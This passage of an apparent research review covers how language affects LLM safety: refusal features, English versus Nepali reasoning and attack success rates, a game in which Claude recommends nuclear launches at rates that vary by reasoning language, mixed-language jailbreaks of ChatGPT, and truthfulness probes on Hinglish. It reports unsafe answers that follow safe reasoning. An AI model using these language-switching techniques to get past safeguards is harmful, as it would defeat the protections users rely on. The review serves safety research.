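Zwirner and colleagues didn't measure refusal, and they used base models without safety training, but their method could separate the two predictions. Researchers could give the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests in English and add a German feature well after layer 10, where Aziz and colleagues' refusal direction had the most effect. They could then measure the probability that the first word of the response opens a refusal in either language. The earlier layers would be unchanged, so any drop in refusal must come from the late layers. Adding a random direction of equal size would show how much of the drop was due to general disruption.

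### When the model reasons in a third language

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can be in a different language from the request and the answer. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that even advanced models often switched to English or produced fragmented reasoning in other languages. Prompting them to reason in the user's language made their answers less accurate. A model may therefore read a request in Nepali, reason in English and answer in Nepali.

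Safe reasoning in English does not seem to guarantee safe answers in other languages. For each non-English request to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, replaced the model's reasoning with the reasoning it had produced for the English version. Across six languages, the average attack success rate changed little, from 16.09% to 16.03% in Qwen and from 8.41% to 7.99% in Gemma.

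The substitution could help only a little on average, because the rates for English requests were already 11.75% and 4.76%. Nepali is more informative because Qwen's rate there was 27.62%, about 16 points above English. With the English reasoning, it rose slightly to 27.94%. On another benchmark, 13.97% of Qwen's Nepali responses combined safe reasoning with an unsafe answer, compared with none in English.

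To find out why, the team measured how much the reasoning contributes to the attention output while the model writes its answer:

R = average of ‖o_reasoning‖² / ‖o_all‖²

The vector o_all is the attention output from all visible tokens, and o_reasoning is the part that comes from the reasoning. The average covers the answer's tokens and the second half of the layers. R was lower in other languages than in English, and languages where it was further below the English value generally had higher attack success rates.

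The team then switched off neurons that ranked as important only when the model reasoned first. The attack success rate against Qwen doubled from 15.5% to 31.1%, while switching off random neurons barely changed it, so these neurons help prevent harmful answers after the model has reasoned. Because the request and the answer were always in the same language, the experiments can't show whether the request's language or the answer's language weakens the influence of the reasoning.

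The language of the reasoning can also change the decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a fictional nuclear-armed country in a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. The model chose a number from 0 (pass) to 10 (launch). In one scenario, where the country was already winning, Touchent varied the languages of the prompt and the reasoning separately for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 30 runs per combination. The table shows how often Sonnet launched.

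| Prompt | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The reasoning language mattered more than the prompt language. But the instruction to reason in a particular language also had a large effect, since Claude launched in only 40% of runs with an English prompt and no such instruction. Japanese may also be a special case, because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons often concerns their victims. Four other models launched in nearly every run whatever the prompt language, so any effect of language would have been hard to detect.

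*Language Matters* (2025) found that reasoning outside dominant "hub" languages reduced toxicity, so the effect may extend beyond nuclear weapons. These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who kept the content of the reasoning fixed. Reasoning in Japanese can change what a model considers, and safe reasoning in English can still fail to control an answer in Nepali.

### Requests that mix languages

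Many people mix languages within a sentence, as speakers of Hindi and English do in Hinglish. Puttaparthi and colleagues tested mixed-language versions of the questions that ChatGPT had refused, and 54 of 1,681 (3.21%) got harmful answers. The prompts also asked for an answer in the non-English language, so the mixing may not have caused all of these failures.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested 190 harmful requests that were partly in English and partly in Spanish or Chinese. Some translations had a statistically clear effect on refusal. But direct comparisons between requests with different parts translated gave no clear result after correction for the study's 46 tests.

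The closest evidence on internal features concerns truthfulness. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) trained linear probes on English or Hindi activations to predict whether an answer would match the reference, then tested them on Hinglish. The table shows the probes' AUROC.

| Model | English probe, before answer | Hindi probe, before answer | English probe, after answer | Hindi probe, after answer |
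|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.898 | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.917 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.991 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.876 | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.964 |

Probes can therefore read the signal in all three kinds of text, and most of the transferred probes came within 0.05 of probes trained on Hinglish. The Hindi probes had an advantage because Singh made the Hinglish by replacing some content words in Hindi sentences with English ones, leaving the Hindi grammar intact. Real Hinglish is less regular and often uses Latin letters, which Verma and colleagues found can change a model's features considerably.

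Another problem is that the probes may partly predict which language the model will answer in. Singh counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference, so a correct English answer to a Hindi question could count as wrong. By this measure, Mistral answered only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions (0.8%) correctly, compared with 60.9% of the English ones.

None of these studies tests a harmfulness or injection probe on code-mixed text. Rassul and Rashid measured only what agents did in response to attacks in English and Kurdish. Researchers could apply Singh's word replacement to matched harmful and harmless requests, replacing the same share of words in both so that the amount of English wouldn't reveal the label.
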